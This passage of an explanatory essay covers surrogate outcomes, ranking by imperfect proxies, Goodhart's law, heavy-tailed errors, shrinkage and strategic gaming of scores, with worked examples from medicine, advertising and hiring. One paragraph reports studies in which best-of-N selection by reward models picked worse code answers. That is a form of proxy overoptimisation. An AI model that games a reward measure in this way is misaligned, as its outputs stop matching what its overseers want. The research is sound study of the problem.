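sign(β̃(x)) = sign(β(x)) for every x.

When there are several possible offers, the condition applies to each pair, so the newspaper can find the best offer for each subscriber, but this doesn't rank the subscribers. If the newspaper has only one discount to give, it would give it to B using Index Q and lose $40, whereas with Index R it would correctly give it to A, even though R has the wrong sign for C. A hospital or advertiser with limited places therefore needs β̃(x) to rank people in the same order as β(x).

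For a decision based on signs, the average loss from using the index is

E[ |β(X)| · 1{β̃(X) and β(X) have different signs} ].

Mistakes do little harm when the true effect is close to zero, and they are rare when few effects are that small. If an intervention clearly helps some groups and clearly loses money on others, the estimates can be quite biased without changing which groups should get it. Yang and colleagues were less confident about newspaper discounts, which lose varying amounts on subscribers who would have stayed anyway. Grouping people by only a few features makes mistakes more likely, because averaging over dissimilar people can bring a group's effect close to zero.

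### The surrogate paradox

Sometimes a treatment's average effect on a surrogate has the opposite sign from its average effect on the true outcome, even across a whole population. Regulators approved a drug because it suppressed irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with more deaths from heart problems. Later trials, described in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, linked the drug to a significantly increased risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

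Chen and colleagues constructed a numerical example in 2007, which Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) repeat in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. In the example, a drug affects survival only through the heart's rhythm, and doctors cannot tell the two types of patient apart.

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
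| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if the rhythm is irregular | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if the rhythm is normal | 98% | 99% |
| Effect of the drug on normal rhythm | −19 points | +97 points |
| Effect of the drug on survival | −18.6 points | +1.0 point |

On average, the drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points, and a normal rhythm raises survival by 30 points. Yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, because nearly all the patients whose rhythm it corrects would have lived anyway, and it disturbs the rhythm of some patients who need a normal rhythm to survive.

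Bibaut and colleagues describe how a change to a streaming service could greatly increase viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to cancel, but slightly reduce it among those who were very likely to. Total viewing would rise even though retention fell.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* repeats three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the link between surrogate and outcome come from a common cause? Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others? In the example, the answer to the last question is yes.

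VanderWeele also gave conditions that rule out the paradox. Let U be all the hidden causes that the surrogate S and the outcome share. For every value of U, the average outcome must never fall as either S or the treatment T rises, and the treatment must never lower the chance that S exceeds any given level. The drug violates the second condition for 30% of patients. Nobody can check these conditions directly because U is hidden.

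Yin and colleagues found a condition that uses only observable shares and one number from earlier research. It applies when S and Y are yes-or-no outcomes, 1 is the good value of each, and the treatment works only through the surrogate. Let γ be the average effect on Y of changing everyone's surrogate from 0 to 1. The treatment improves the outcome on average if

γ > P(S = 0 | T = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | T = 0).

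If treatment moved everybody from a bad surrogate to a good one, its effect would be γ. The actual effect is smaller because some treated people still have a bad surrogate, and some untreated people already have both a good surrogate and a good outcome. If γ exceeds the sum of these two shares, the effect must be positive. In the example the shares are 7% and 30.2%, so γ would have to exceed 37.2 points, but it is only 30.1. Yin and colleagues give a second threshold, and exceeding either one is enough, but the second is higher here, at about 62 points.

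### A correct average does not secure the order

If doctors could distinguish the two types of patient, ranking them by the drug's effect on rhythm would correctly put the 70% first, even though the average effect has the wrong sign.

The reverse can happen too. When the treatment works only through a yes-or-no surrogate and no hidden cause affects both outcomes, the effect on the later outcome is a product:

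β(x) = β_S(x) · v(x),

where v(x) is the effect of the surrogate on the outcome. Take two groups of patients in whom a drug for high blood pressure works as follows.

| Group | Rise in the share with controlled blood pressure | Effect of control on survival | Effect of the drug on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 40 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| Older patients | 20 points | 50 points | 10 points |

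The drug improves the surrogate and the outcome in both groups, so there is no paradox in either group or on average. Ranking by the effect on blood pressure still puts the wrong group first. As with uneven recording rates, the order flips when v and β_S differ between two groups in opposite directions and v differs by the larger factor.

A surrogate index can correct this, because its first step estimates how much the surrogate matters for people with each set of features. But the analyst has to include the relevant features in that step. If the index leaves out age, it gives both groups the same v and ranks them by blood pressure again.

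Even a group that benefits on average can contain many people whom the treatment harms. Ma and colleagues constructed a population in which treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and Prentice's criterion holds in the data. The treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but it helps 26.5% of people and harms 23.5%, with the harm coming through a route that bypasses the surrogate. A trial can't identify the harmed people individually because no one's outcome can be observed both with and without treatment, a limit stressed in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). At best, features can separate groups in which harm is more or less common.

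### When two effects depend on the same trait

The conditions so far concern how the intervention reaches the later outcome, but Fernández-Loría and Loría argue that the ranking can be right even if the intervention does not act through the early outcome. An advertisement might send some people to a shop's website and others straight to its nearest branch. The advertisement then does not increase purchases in the branch through website visits, and Prentice's criterion fails. But if interest in the product determines how strongly people respond in both ways, the people whose visits increase most will also be the ones whose purchases increase most.

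Suppose the surrogate effect and the effect on the later outcome both rise with one hidden trait, L, and the features predict both effects only through L. The amenability argument then applies with the surrogate effect in place of the baseline. If person i's distribution of L dominates person j's, ranking by the surrogate effect correctly puts i above j, but it can put two people in the wrong order if their distributions cross.

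The argument also applies when the two effects come from different interventions. A company that has tested an email could use the email's effects to decide whom to phone, if the same trait makes people responsive to both.

Purchases usually depend on more than interest, because people also need money. Suppose each customer has an interest score and a purchasing-power score from 1 to 3, and an ad has these effects, in percentage points:

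effect on visits = 4 × interest + 1 × purchasing power

effect on purchases = 0.2 × interest + 0.5 × purchasing power

| Customer | Interest | Purchasing power | Effect on visits | Effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 3 | 3 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Student | 3 | 1 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Executive | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Casual shopper | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 |

Both traits raise both effects, yet ranking by visits puts the student ahead of the executive. If the advertiser can reach only two of the four customers, it picks the collector and the student and gets 3.2 points of extra purchases instead of 3.8. This mistake occurs whenever one customer has more interest, the other has more money, and the gap in money is between 0.4 and 4 times the gap in interest. Outside that range, both formulas give the same order.

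This matters more when there are more students and executives. The correlation between the two effects is 0.59 if the two traits vary equally and are unrelated. It rises to 0.94 if the traits have a correlation of 0.8, so that most customers resemble the collector or the casual shopper. In simulations with two and with six traits, Fernández-Loría and Loría likewise found that the surrogate remained informative if the traits were correlated or if each trait had similar importance for both effects. Even the weaker correlation may be enough if the effect on purchases is much harder to estimate.

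In Criteo's advertising data, ranking users by the ads' estimated effect on visits picked out those with large effects on conversions about as well as ranking them by the estimated effect on conversions. With either ranking, the average effect on conversions in the top 10% was about seven times that of all users. The effect on visits could not be used to estimate the size of the effect on conversions, however, because it was about ten times as large on average.

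### Five questions about a surrogate

Fernández-Loría and Loría suggest that an organisation without data on the later outcome work through these questions in order:

1. Is it reasonable to think that the same hidden traits govern both effects? If not, there is no reason to expect the surrogate to help.
2. Do those traits push both effects in the same direction? If not, the surrogate may systematically misorder people.
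3. Does a single trait account for most of the variation in both effects? If so, the surrogate is likely to rank people well, and the remaining questions are unnecessary.
4. If several traits matter, do people who are high on one tend to be high on the others? If so, the surrogate is again likely to work.
5. Are the traits that matter most for one effect also the most important for the other? If not, theory gives no support for using the surrogate, though it might still work.

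The advertiser in the example passes the first two questions but fails the third and fifth, so its decision depends on whether interested customers also tend to have money.

The organisation can answer only the fourth question without the later outcome, and only if it knows which traits to measure. It could survey its customers about their income and interests. The other questions are about how traits affect the response of the later outcome, which data on visits cannot show. Fernández-Loría and Loría therefore offer the questions as a guide to reasoning, not as a test.

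### Two studies of customer retention

Yang and colleagues checked surrogates against the later outcome in an experiment at *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018 the newspaper gave 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers an eight-week discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. They were selected at random, with better odds for those a model predicted would cancel. The surrogates were the revenue from each subscriber over the next six months and the number of articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections.

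The resulting policy would give discounts to 21% of subscribers. Based on the index, it would bring in $40 more per subscriber over three years than giving none (95% interval $10 to $75). It favoured newer subscribers and those most likely to cancel, but some subscribers with a very low risk of cancelling, whom a ranking by risk would have put last, were even more likely to get a discount.

After 18 months Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 18-month revenue as the later outcome, which they could now observe. They compared policies on subscribers whose data they had not used for training:

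- The policy based on six months of surrogates earned $8 less per subscriber than one trained on actual 18-month revenue, but the interval ran from $24 less to $5 more.
- Policies that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts.
- An index built from only one month of data did not beat giving no discounts either. The discount lasted eight weeks, so nobody had yet faced the return to full price.

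The first result is encouraging but weak. The test data contained only about 160 subscribers with a discount, and a loss of $24 would be large next to a projected three-year gain of $40. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers, but two unrelated policies would agree on 67% if each gave discounts to 21% of subscribers. The newspaper also had no limit on how many subscriptions it could discount, so the study tested whether the signs of the effects were right and didn't test whether the subscribers were in the right order.

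A second experiment in July 2019 covered about 95,000 subscribers and six offers, including a gift card and a simple thank-you email. The best policy left 23% of subscribers alone, sent 25% only the thank-you email, and gave nearly everyone else one of the two smallest discounts. The projected gain was $30 per subscriber over three years. The paper's headline figure of $4 to 5 million is the sum of such projections for the two experiments, so it depends on the index being right.

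Huang and Ascarza (2024), in *Doing More with Less*, make the stronger claim that short-term signals can rank customers better than the long-term outcome itself. They show this in theory, in simulations and in a real application. Long-term outcomes such as total spending are noisier because unexplained differences between customers add up over time. Suppose an offer raises spending by $2 a month for three months and then wears off. The total effect is $6 after three months and still $6 after three years. But a customer who always spends $20 a month more than the model predicts is $60 above the prediction after three months and $720 above after three years. With noise 12 times as large, a company needs 144 times as many customers to estimate the same effect equally well.

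They also recommend building the index from two models, one for when a customer last bought something and one for how often they buy. A customer who has bought nothing for two months may have left or may just buy rarely, and a single model that mixes the two adds noise. In their tests, the separate models outperformed existing ways of predicting the later outcome.

### What online platforms have learned

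*Evaluating for the long term* collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who met for a day. Most of them thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. The exceptions were mostly in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive charging in games, and changes to content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some of its clickbait penalties for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

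Changes in the size of an effect are more common. In an experiment at Pinterest, notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

The experts found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome. They distrusted indexes learned from ordinary records, because people with more free time are more active in both the short and long run. In Pandora's experiment, methods based on such records were often biased and sometimes got the sign of the effect wrong. Indexes learned from past experiments avoid that problem but need at least as many long experiments as surrogates, and few platforms have enough.

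In one of the larger checks, published by Netflix, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that decisions based on an early index agreed with those based on two months of data in about 95% of tests. The index flagged 65% of the changes that were significant improvements at two months, and 79% of the changes it flagged as improvements were confirmed. These figures imply that only about one test in ten showed a significant improvement, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

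Nearly all of this experience concerns whether to launch a change for everybody, which depends on the sign of an average. A platform could get every such decision right and still not know which users benefit most. The experts also warned that an index works best for the kind of change it was learned from. One of them described a team that notices a link between activity at seven days and activity at 60 days, then sends a notification every seventh day. Activity at seven days rises but no longer predicts who will still be there at 60.

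## Why the highest scorers are often not the best on the true quantity

The team that sends a notification every seventh day raises activity at seven days and ruins it as a forecast. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it can happen:

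- Regressional: high scores are partly luck, so an organisation that selects high scorers also selects lucky people.
- Extremal: the proxy follows the true quantity over the usual range but not at extreme values.
- Causal: the decision maker's own action breaks the link between the two, as the notifications do.
- Adversarial: other people have goals of their own and act in ways that break the link, for example by gaming the measure.

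The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law can occur without anyone reacting to the proxy. They can affect a hospital's ranking even if no patient or doctor knows the ranking exists.

### Regression toward the mean

Suppose each patient's score is their need plus an error unrelated to need. A patient can score very high because their need is very great, or because their need is fairly great and they also have a large positive error. Fairly great need is much more common, so many of the top places go to patients whose errors raised their scores.

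The size of this effect is easy to work out when need and score are jointly normal. Let M be need and S the score, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

E[M | S = s] = ρ·s.

With a correlation of 0.7, a patient whose score is 2 standard deviations above average has an expected need of 1.4. Averaging over everyone above a cutoff c gives

E[M | S > c] = ρ·E[S | S > c].

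The top 1% of any normal distribution average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The 1% of patients with the highest scores therefore have an average need of 0.7 × 2.67 = 1.87, while the 1% with the greatest need average 2.67. Because need and scores have the same distribution, the first average is 0.7 times the second at every cutoff.

Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, calls this ratio selective efficiency. It is the gain over random selection from selecting on the score, divided by the gain from selecting on the true quantity. It equals the correlation between the two if the expected true quantity rises in a straight line with the score and the two distributions have the same shape. Otherwise, an analyst has to calculate it separately at each cutoff. In Brogden's worked example, the true quantity averages 4.00 across all 51 people, 4.91 among the 12 selected by score, and 6.02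 among the best 12, so the efficiency is 0.91/2.02, or 0.45.

The two selected groups can have few members in common even when the efficiency is high. Their overlap is the share of selected people who also belong to the true top group:

overlap = P(M > c and S > c) / P(S > c).

| Share selected | Average need, selecting by score | Best possible average | Share of the attainable gain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
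| 50% | 0.56 | 0.80 | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.75 | 70% | 47% |
| 1% | 1.87 | 2.67 | 70% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 2.36 | 3.37 | 70% | 16% |

A hospital with 100 places for 10,000 patients would therefore give only about 27 of them to the 100 patients with the greatest need, though most of the other 73 patients selected would also have well above average need. For any correlation below 1, the overlap between the patients selected and those with the greatest need falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, so it is a poor measure of how much good a selective programme does. Normalized Qini, which averages the gain across capacities, is 0.7 here because the gain is 70% of the best possible at every capacity.

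A higher score still means a higher expected need, even with regression toward the mean. But a hospital that takes the scores at face value overestimates the need of its highest scorers. If the score is need plus error and its correlation with need is 0.7, the top 1% have scores averaging 3.81 standard deviations of need above the mean, of which 1.87 is need and 1.94 is error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' rule is enough. The hospital replaces each score with the expected need given that score. It does this by multiplying the score's distance from the average by the score's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in need. Reliability is the square of the correlation, or 0.49 here. If reliability is the same for everyone, the correction changes the estimates of need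 without changing the ranking.

### When the relation changes at the top

A proxy can also stop following the true quantity at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. An analyst may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the ordinary range. Or a different process may take over, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes it read too low. Ranking by highest baseline has a similar problem above the baseline where the effect peaks, because a higher baseline there means a smaller effect.

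Earnings and intelligence may be another example, though the evidence conflicts. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used test scores from the military conscription of 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with earnings overall, but levelled off at about one standard deviation above average among men earning more than €60,000 a year. The top 1% scored slightly lower than those just below them. But *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) reports the opposite pattern in Finland and Norway. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* also finds that the relation gets steeper near the top, whether one averages ability at each level of earnings or earnings at each level of ability.

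An employer who used past earnings as a proxy for ability would learn almost nothing about the relative ability of the highest earners if the Swedish pattern held, but a great deal if the other pattern did. The overall correlation between earnings and ability could be strong in both cases. An organisation with few places to fill therefore needs evidence of how well the proxy works at the top of its own list, where it has the fewest people to study.

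Popular music shows a clearer reversal. In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than about 40th to 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. Liu and Tsay attribute this to word of mouth, which multiplies early luck and so makes a huge hit a sign of extraordinary luck more than of extraordinary talent.

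### Errors with heavy tails

Luck of this kind has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Normally distributed errors have light tails. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of normally distributed values that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. Half of all new firms had a skill of 1 and the rest a skill of 0. A firm's performance was its skill plus a random error that never changed, and in each period new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. With normally distributed errors, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With errors from a very heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with one degree of freedom, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly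 50%.

To see why, suppose half of all patients have a need of 1 and half have a need of 0, and each score is the need plus an error with density f. The odds that a patient with a score of s has a need of 1 are f(s − 1)/f(s). The table gives the corresponding probabilities for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution has tails that fall exponentially.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
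|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 62% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, one degree of freedom | 67% | 67% | 55% | 50.5% |

A patient in high need scores 10 if their error is 9, and a patient in low need scores 10 if their error is 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is more than 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. Under the t-distribution it is only 1.23 times as likely, so a score of 10 is almost no evidence of high or low need. A hospital that ranks by score then puts a patient who scores 10 ahead of one who scores 3, although the patient who scores 3 is more likely to be in high need. This happens even though the errors have the same distribution for everyone and are unrelated to need.

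Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. Let the score be M + ε, where the error ε is independent of the true quantity M. As the cutoff t rises, the average true quantity above it, E[M | M + ε ≥ t], falls back to the population average, E[M], under these conditions:

- M has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, nearly all of it usually comes from one of them. Formally, P(ε₁ + ε₂ > t)/P(ε > t) approaches 2.
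- M has a lighter tail than the error by more than a linear factor: tᵖ·P(M > t)/P(ε > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1.

If the error instead has a tail so light that P(ε > t + 1)/P(ε > t) approaches 0 as t grows, and the true quantity M has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average M among people above the cutoff grows without bound as the cutoff rises. Heavy-tailed errors are less of a concern when M is heavy-tailed too.

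*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the order to be right. If errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, the expected true quantity never falls as the score rises, however the true quantity is distributed. Concavity means that each extra unit of error reduces the density by at least as large a factor as the unit before. Without it, the order fails for some populations. Normal and Laplace errors meet the condition, but Student's t errors do not.

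In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish weak Goodhart, where further selection on the proxy is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal determines which occurs.

Measuring people repeatedly can help. When Denrell and colleagues drew a new error for each firm in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the heavy-tailed distribution, because a firm could no longer survive on one extremely lucky draw. A hospital could similarly require a high score in two separate years, provided the errors in those years are unrelated.

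Even when errors have light tails, the highest scorers can be a poor choice if the spread of the errors depends on the true quantity. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for patients in high need and 2 for patients in low need. The probability of high need falls from 69% at a score of 1 to 45% at a score of 3 and under 2% at a score of 5. Choosing the highest scorers is then worse than choosing at random, because large errors occur mainly among patients in low need.

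AI developers face the same problem when they have a language model write N answers to a question and return the one scored highest by a reward model, a second model trained to predict quality. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They suggested that where heavy selection had made outputs worse in earlier work, the cause was errors that depended on quality. In October 2026 Gui and colleagues reported tests of 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, the share of correct programs was highest when it chose between two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes selecting more cautiously when the scores themselves have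 a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but they found that a simple measure of the spread of the top scores did not predict where selection would go wrong. Predicting it well required knowing which answers were correct.

### When some scores are less reliable than others

A hospital knows much more about patients it has treated for years than about new ones. Suppose regular and new patients each make up half of the list, and need averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points for regular patients and 15 for new ones. The reliability of a score is then 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80 for regular patients and 100/(100 + 225) = 0.31 for new patients.

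Although the two groups have identical needs, new patients' scores vary more. New patients therefore make up 76% of the top 10% of the ranking and 98% of the top 1%, and the same shares of the bottom 10% and bottom 1%. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves that the group with the more precise estimates is underrepresented when an organisation selects fewer than half of the candidates, and overrepresented when it selects more than half.

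Bayes' rule now changes the order as well as the sizes, because each group has its own reliability, R:

shrunk score = group average + R × (score − group average).

A new patient who scores 80 has a shrunk score of 50 + 0.31 × 30, or about 59. A regular patient who scores 70 has a shrunk score of 50 + 0.80 × 20 = 66 and so ranks higher. Low scores move up toward 50, so a new patient who scores 20 rises to about 41, while a regular patient who scores 30 rises only to 34. A prediction model can do some of this shrinking itself if its features include how much the hospital knows about each patient.

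Shrinking the scores lets the hospital select patients with the highest average need these data allow, but it looks unfair to new patients. The table compares three ways of choosing the 1% of patients who get places. Its last two columns show the chance of getting a place for a patient whose true need is 75, high enough to be in the true top 1%.

| Ranking | New patients among those selected | Average need of those selected | Chance for a new patient with a need of 75 | Chance for a regular patient with a need of 75 |
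|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 98% | 63.9 | 21% | 0.7% |
| Shrunk scores | 2% | 71.7 | 1% | 65% |
| Separate lists with equal places | 50% | 69.3 | 13% | 42% |

With shrunk scores, a new patient in great need has almost no chance of a place, only because the hospital knows little about them. Raw scores are just as unequal in the other direction, and worse at finding need. They give most of the places to new patients whose scores have large errors, at the expense of regular patients whose need is well documented. Separate lists are a reasonable compromise. In this example, the average need of the patients they select is 2.4 points lower than with shrunk scores but 5.4 points higher than with raw scores.

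The objection is stronger when the groups have different averages. Suppose two patients both score 70 with a reliability of 0.5, but one's group averages 50 and the other's averages 40. Their shrunk scores are 60 and 55, so the second patient ranks lower because of other people's needs. If the averages are right, these are the best estimates available from the score and the group. A hospital may still refuse to count race or neighbourhood against a patient and shrink everyone toward a common average, even though the estimates will be somewhat less accurate.

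The group averages may also be wrong. Shrinkage corrects for noise but not for bias. If a proxy understates the needs of a whole group, as cost did for Black patients, the group's average is too low. Shrinking toward that average brings the same error into every member's score, especially for the patients the hospital knows least about.

Better measurement avoids the choice between these kinds of unfairness, but it may take many measurements. The hospital would need to average nine independent measurements of each new patient, each as noisy as the present score, to reduce their errors from 15 points to 5, the same as for regular patients.

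## When people change their behaviour because they are ranked

Once a job, a loan or a grant depends on a score, people have a reason to work on the score itself. A job applicant may buy coaching for the selection test, and a borrower may close accounts to look safer. Gaming means effort that raises a person's score without changing the true quantity. If M is the true quantity and g is the number of points a person gains by gaming, then, leaving other errors aside,

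S = M + g.

Suppose person i has the higher true quantity. Gaming puts person j ahead if

gⱼ − gᵢ > Mᵢ − Mⱼ.

Like any other bias, gaming can change the order of a ranking only if it raises some people's scores more than others'. Heavy gaming can therefore leave the order intact, while a small amount can change it if it is uneven. For example, an employer might rank four applicants by a test of ability.

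| Applicant | Ability | Score if everyone gains 10 | Score if abler applicants gain more | Score if gains are unrelated to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 80 | 90 | 95 | 85 |
| Beth | 70 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Carl | 60 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Dana | 50 | 60 | 50 | 65 |

If gaming adds 10 points to everyone's score, the order stays the same. If more able applicants gain more, gaming is an aligned bias and even helps the ranking. In the last column, Amir gains 5 points, Beth 30, Carl none and Dana 15. These gains have no correlation with ability, and the order becomes Beth, Amir, Dana, Carl. An employer with two jobs to fill still hires the right pair, but an employer with only one hires Beth instead of Amir.

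### Effort that changes the true quantity as well

Some preparation makes people better at the job. Let e be the points that a person's effort adds to their score, and let b be the change in the true quantity per point added. The true quantity becomes M + b·e and the score becomes M + e, so the score is too high by (1 − b)·e. If b is 1, as when students learn the whole subject to pass an exam, the score is correct. If b is 0, the effort is pure gaming. b can also be negative, if the effort takes time away from something more valuable.

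| Applicant | Score | Ability if b = 0.5 | Ability if b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 85 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Beth | 100 | 85 | 55 |
| Carl | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dana | 65 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

If half of each gain in test score is a real gain in ability, Beth has become the most able applicant and deserves first place. If each point gained instead lowers ability by half a point, she still comes first on the test but is now less able than Carl.

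Negative values of b are typical of the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Employers often pay fixed wages, even though economic theory seems to favour rewards for performance. The paper's model can explain this even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs combine several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers earn more from an hour of test practice than from an hour spent on writing or curiosity, so they spend more time on test practice. When the neglected tasks matter enough, a fixed wage produces better work than a bonus. Promoting the teachers with the best test scores creates the same incentive as a bonus, so a school can correctly identify who raises scores most and still end up with worse teaching.

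### Why higher stakes make a score less informative

People game more when more depends on the score. Let s be the stakes and γ a person's gaming ability, the points they gain per unit of stakes, so that

S = M + s·γ.

Suppose γ is 1 for Amir, 6 for Beth, 0 for Carl and 3 for Dana. The unrelated gains in the first table correspond to stakes of 5.

| Stakes | Amir | Beth | Carl | Dana | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
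| 1 | 81 | 76 | 60 | 53 | Amir, Beth, Carl, Dana |
| 5 | 85 | 100 | 60 | 65 | Beth, Amir, Dana, Carl |
| 20 | 100 | 190 | 60 | 110 | Beth, Dana, Amir, Carl |

At stakes of 20, the test ranks the applicants exactly by gaming ability, and an employer with two jobs hires Dana, the least able of the four, ahead of Amir. In a large population where M and γ are uncorrelated, with standard deviations σ_M and σ_γ,

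Corr(S, M) = σ_M / √(σ_M² + s²·σ_γ²).

The damage from the spread in gaming ability therefore grows with the stakes.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a more general version, in which people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and in their ability to game the measure. As incentives grow, observers learn more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. Sharing a score more widely can therefore make it less informative for those who already use it. If landlords start checking the credit scores that banks already use, borrowers have more reason to game them, and banks may learn less from them.

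Even when the stakes are high, a score can rank everyone correctly if people with a higher true quantity always find it easier to raise their scores and do not otherwise differ in gaming ability. Economists know this from Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal to employers.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

A decision maker can reduce gaming by making less depend on the data. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far to go. Suppose an agency sets each person's grant at β·S plus a constant, and wants the grant to match M. People gain more from each point when β is larger, so the stakes are β and S = M + β·γ. If M and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is

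(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the error from paying for gaming.

An agency that has never used the score has no gaming in its data, so the score has a weight of 1 in the best prediction of M. Once people respond to that weight, the best weight falls to 0.5. If the agency keeps updating, the weight β settles at about 0.68, where β = 1/(1 + β²). The prediction error is smallest at a lower weight, about 0.59.

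| Weight on the score | Correlation between score and true quantity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores gaming) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (smallest error) | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below the fixed point under much broader conditions. The fit is best at the fixed point, so lowering the weight slightly from there barely worsens the fit but reduces gaming.

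The lower weight is hard to maintain. At 0.59, people game less and the data become more reliable, so the best prediction from those data uses a weight of 0.74. If the agency raises the weight to match, people soon game more again. In a competitive market it may have to raise the weight anyway, since a bank that underuses credit scores loses business to banks that use them fully.

If an organisation only ranks people, multiplying every score by 0.59 does not discourage gaming, because the order and the prize stay the same. To reduce gaming, the organisation has to give more weight to features that are harder to game, or make less depend on a person's place in the ranking.

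### Who moves first and what each side knows

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), *Strategic Classification*, a player called Jury announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a player called Contestant sees the rule and changes their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. Jury wants the rule that works best after Contestant has responded, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Jury has perfect information in one version of the game, but in another it has only a sample of people whose correct classification it knows.

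For example, a bank may want to lend to everyone whose creditworthiness is at least 60, when a loan is worth enough that anyone would game their score by up to 10 points to get one. The bank should therefore set its cutoff at 70. People between 60 and 70 raise their scores to 70, people below 60 cannot reach the cutoff, and people above 70 do nothing. The bank selects the right borrowers but can no longer rank those who started between 60 and 70, because they all have the same score. If it later has money for only half as many loans, it cannot tell which of the borrowers tied at 70 to drop. Those borrowers also went to the trouble of raising their scores, which would have been unnecessary if nobody gamed and the cutoff were 60.

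If half the applicants can raise their scores by 20 points and the other half can't raise theirs at all, the bank will make mistakes at any cutoff, and moving the cutoff only changes the mix. With a cutoff at 70, for example, it lends to people with a creditworthiness of 50 who raised their scores and rejects people at 69 who couldn't.

Hardt and colleagues show that for arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. For a class of costs called separable, *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule is always a threshold, as it was for the bank when everyone could gain 10 points.

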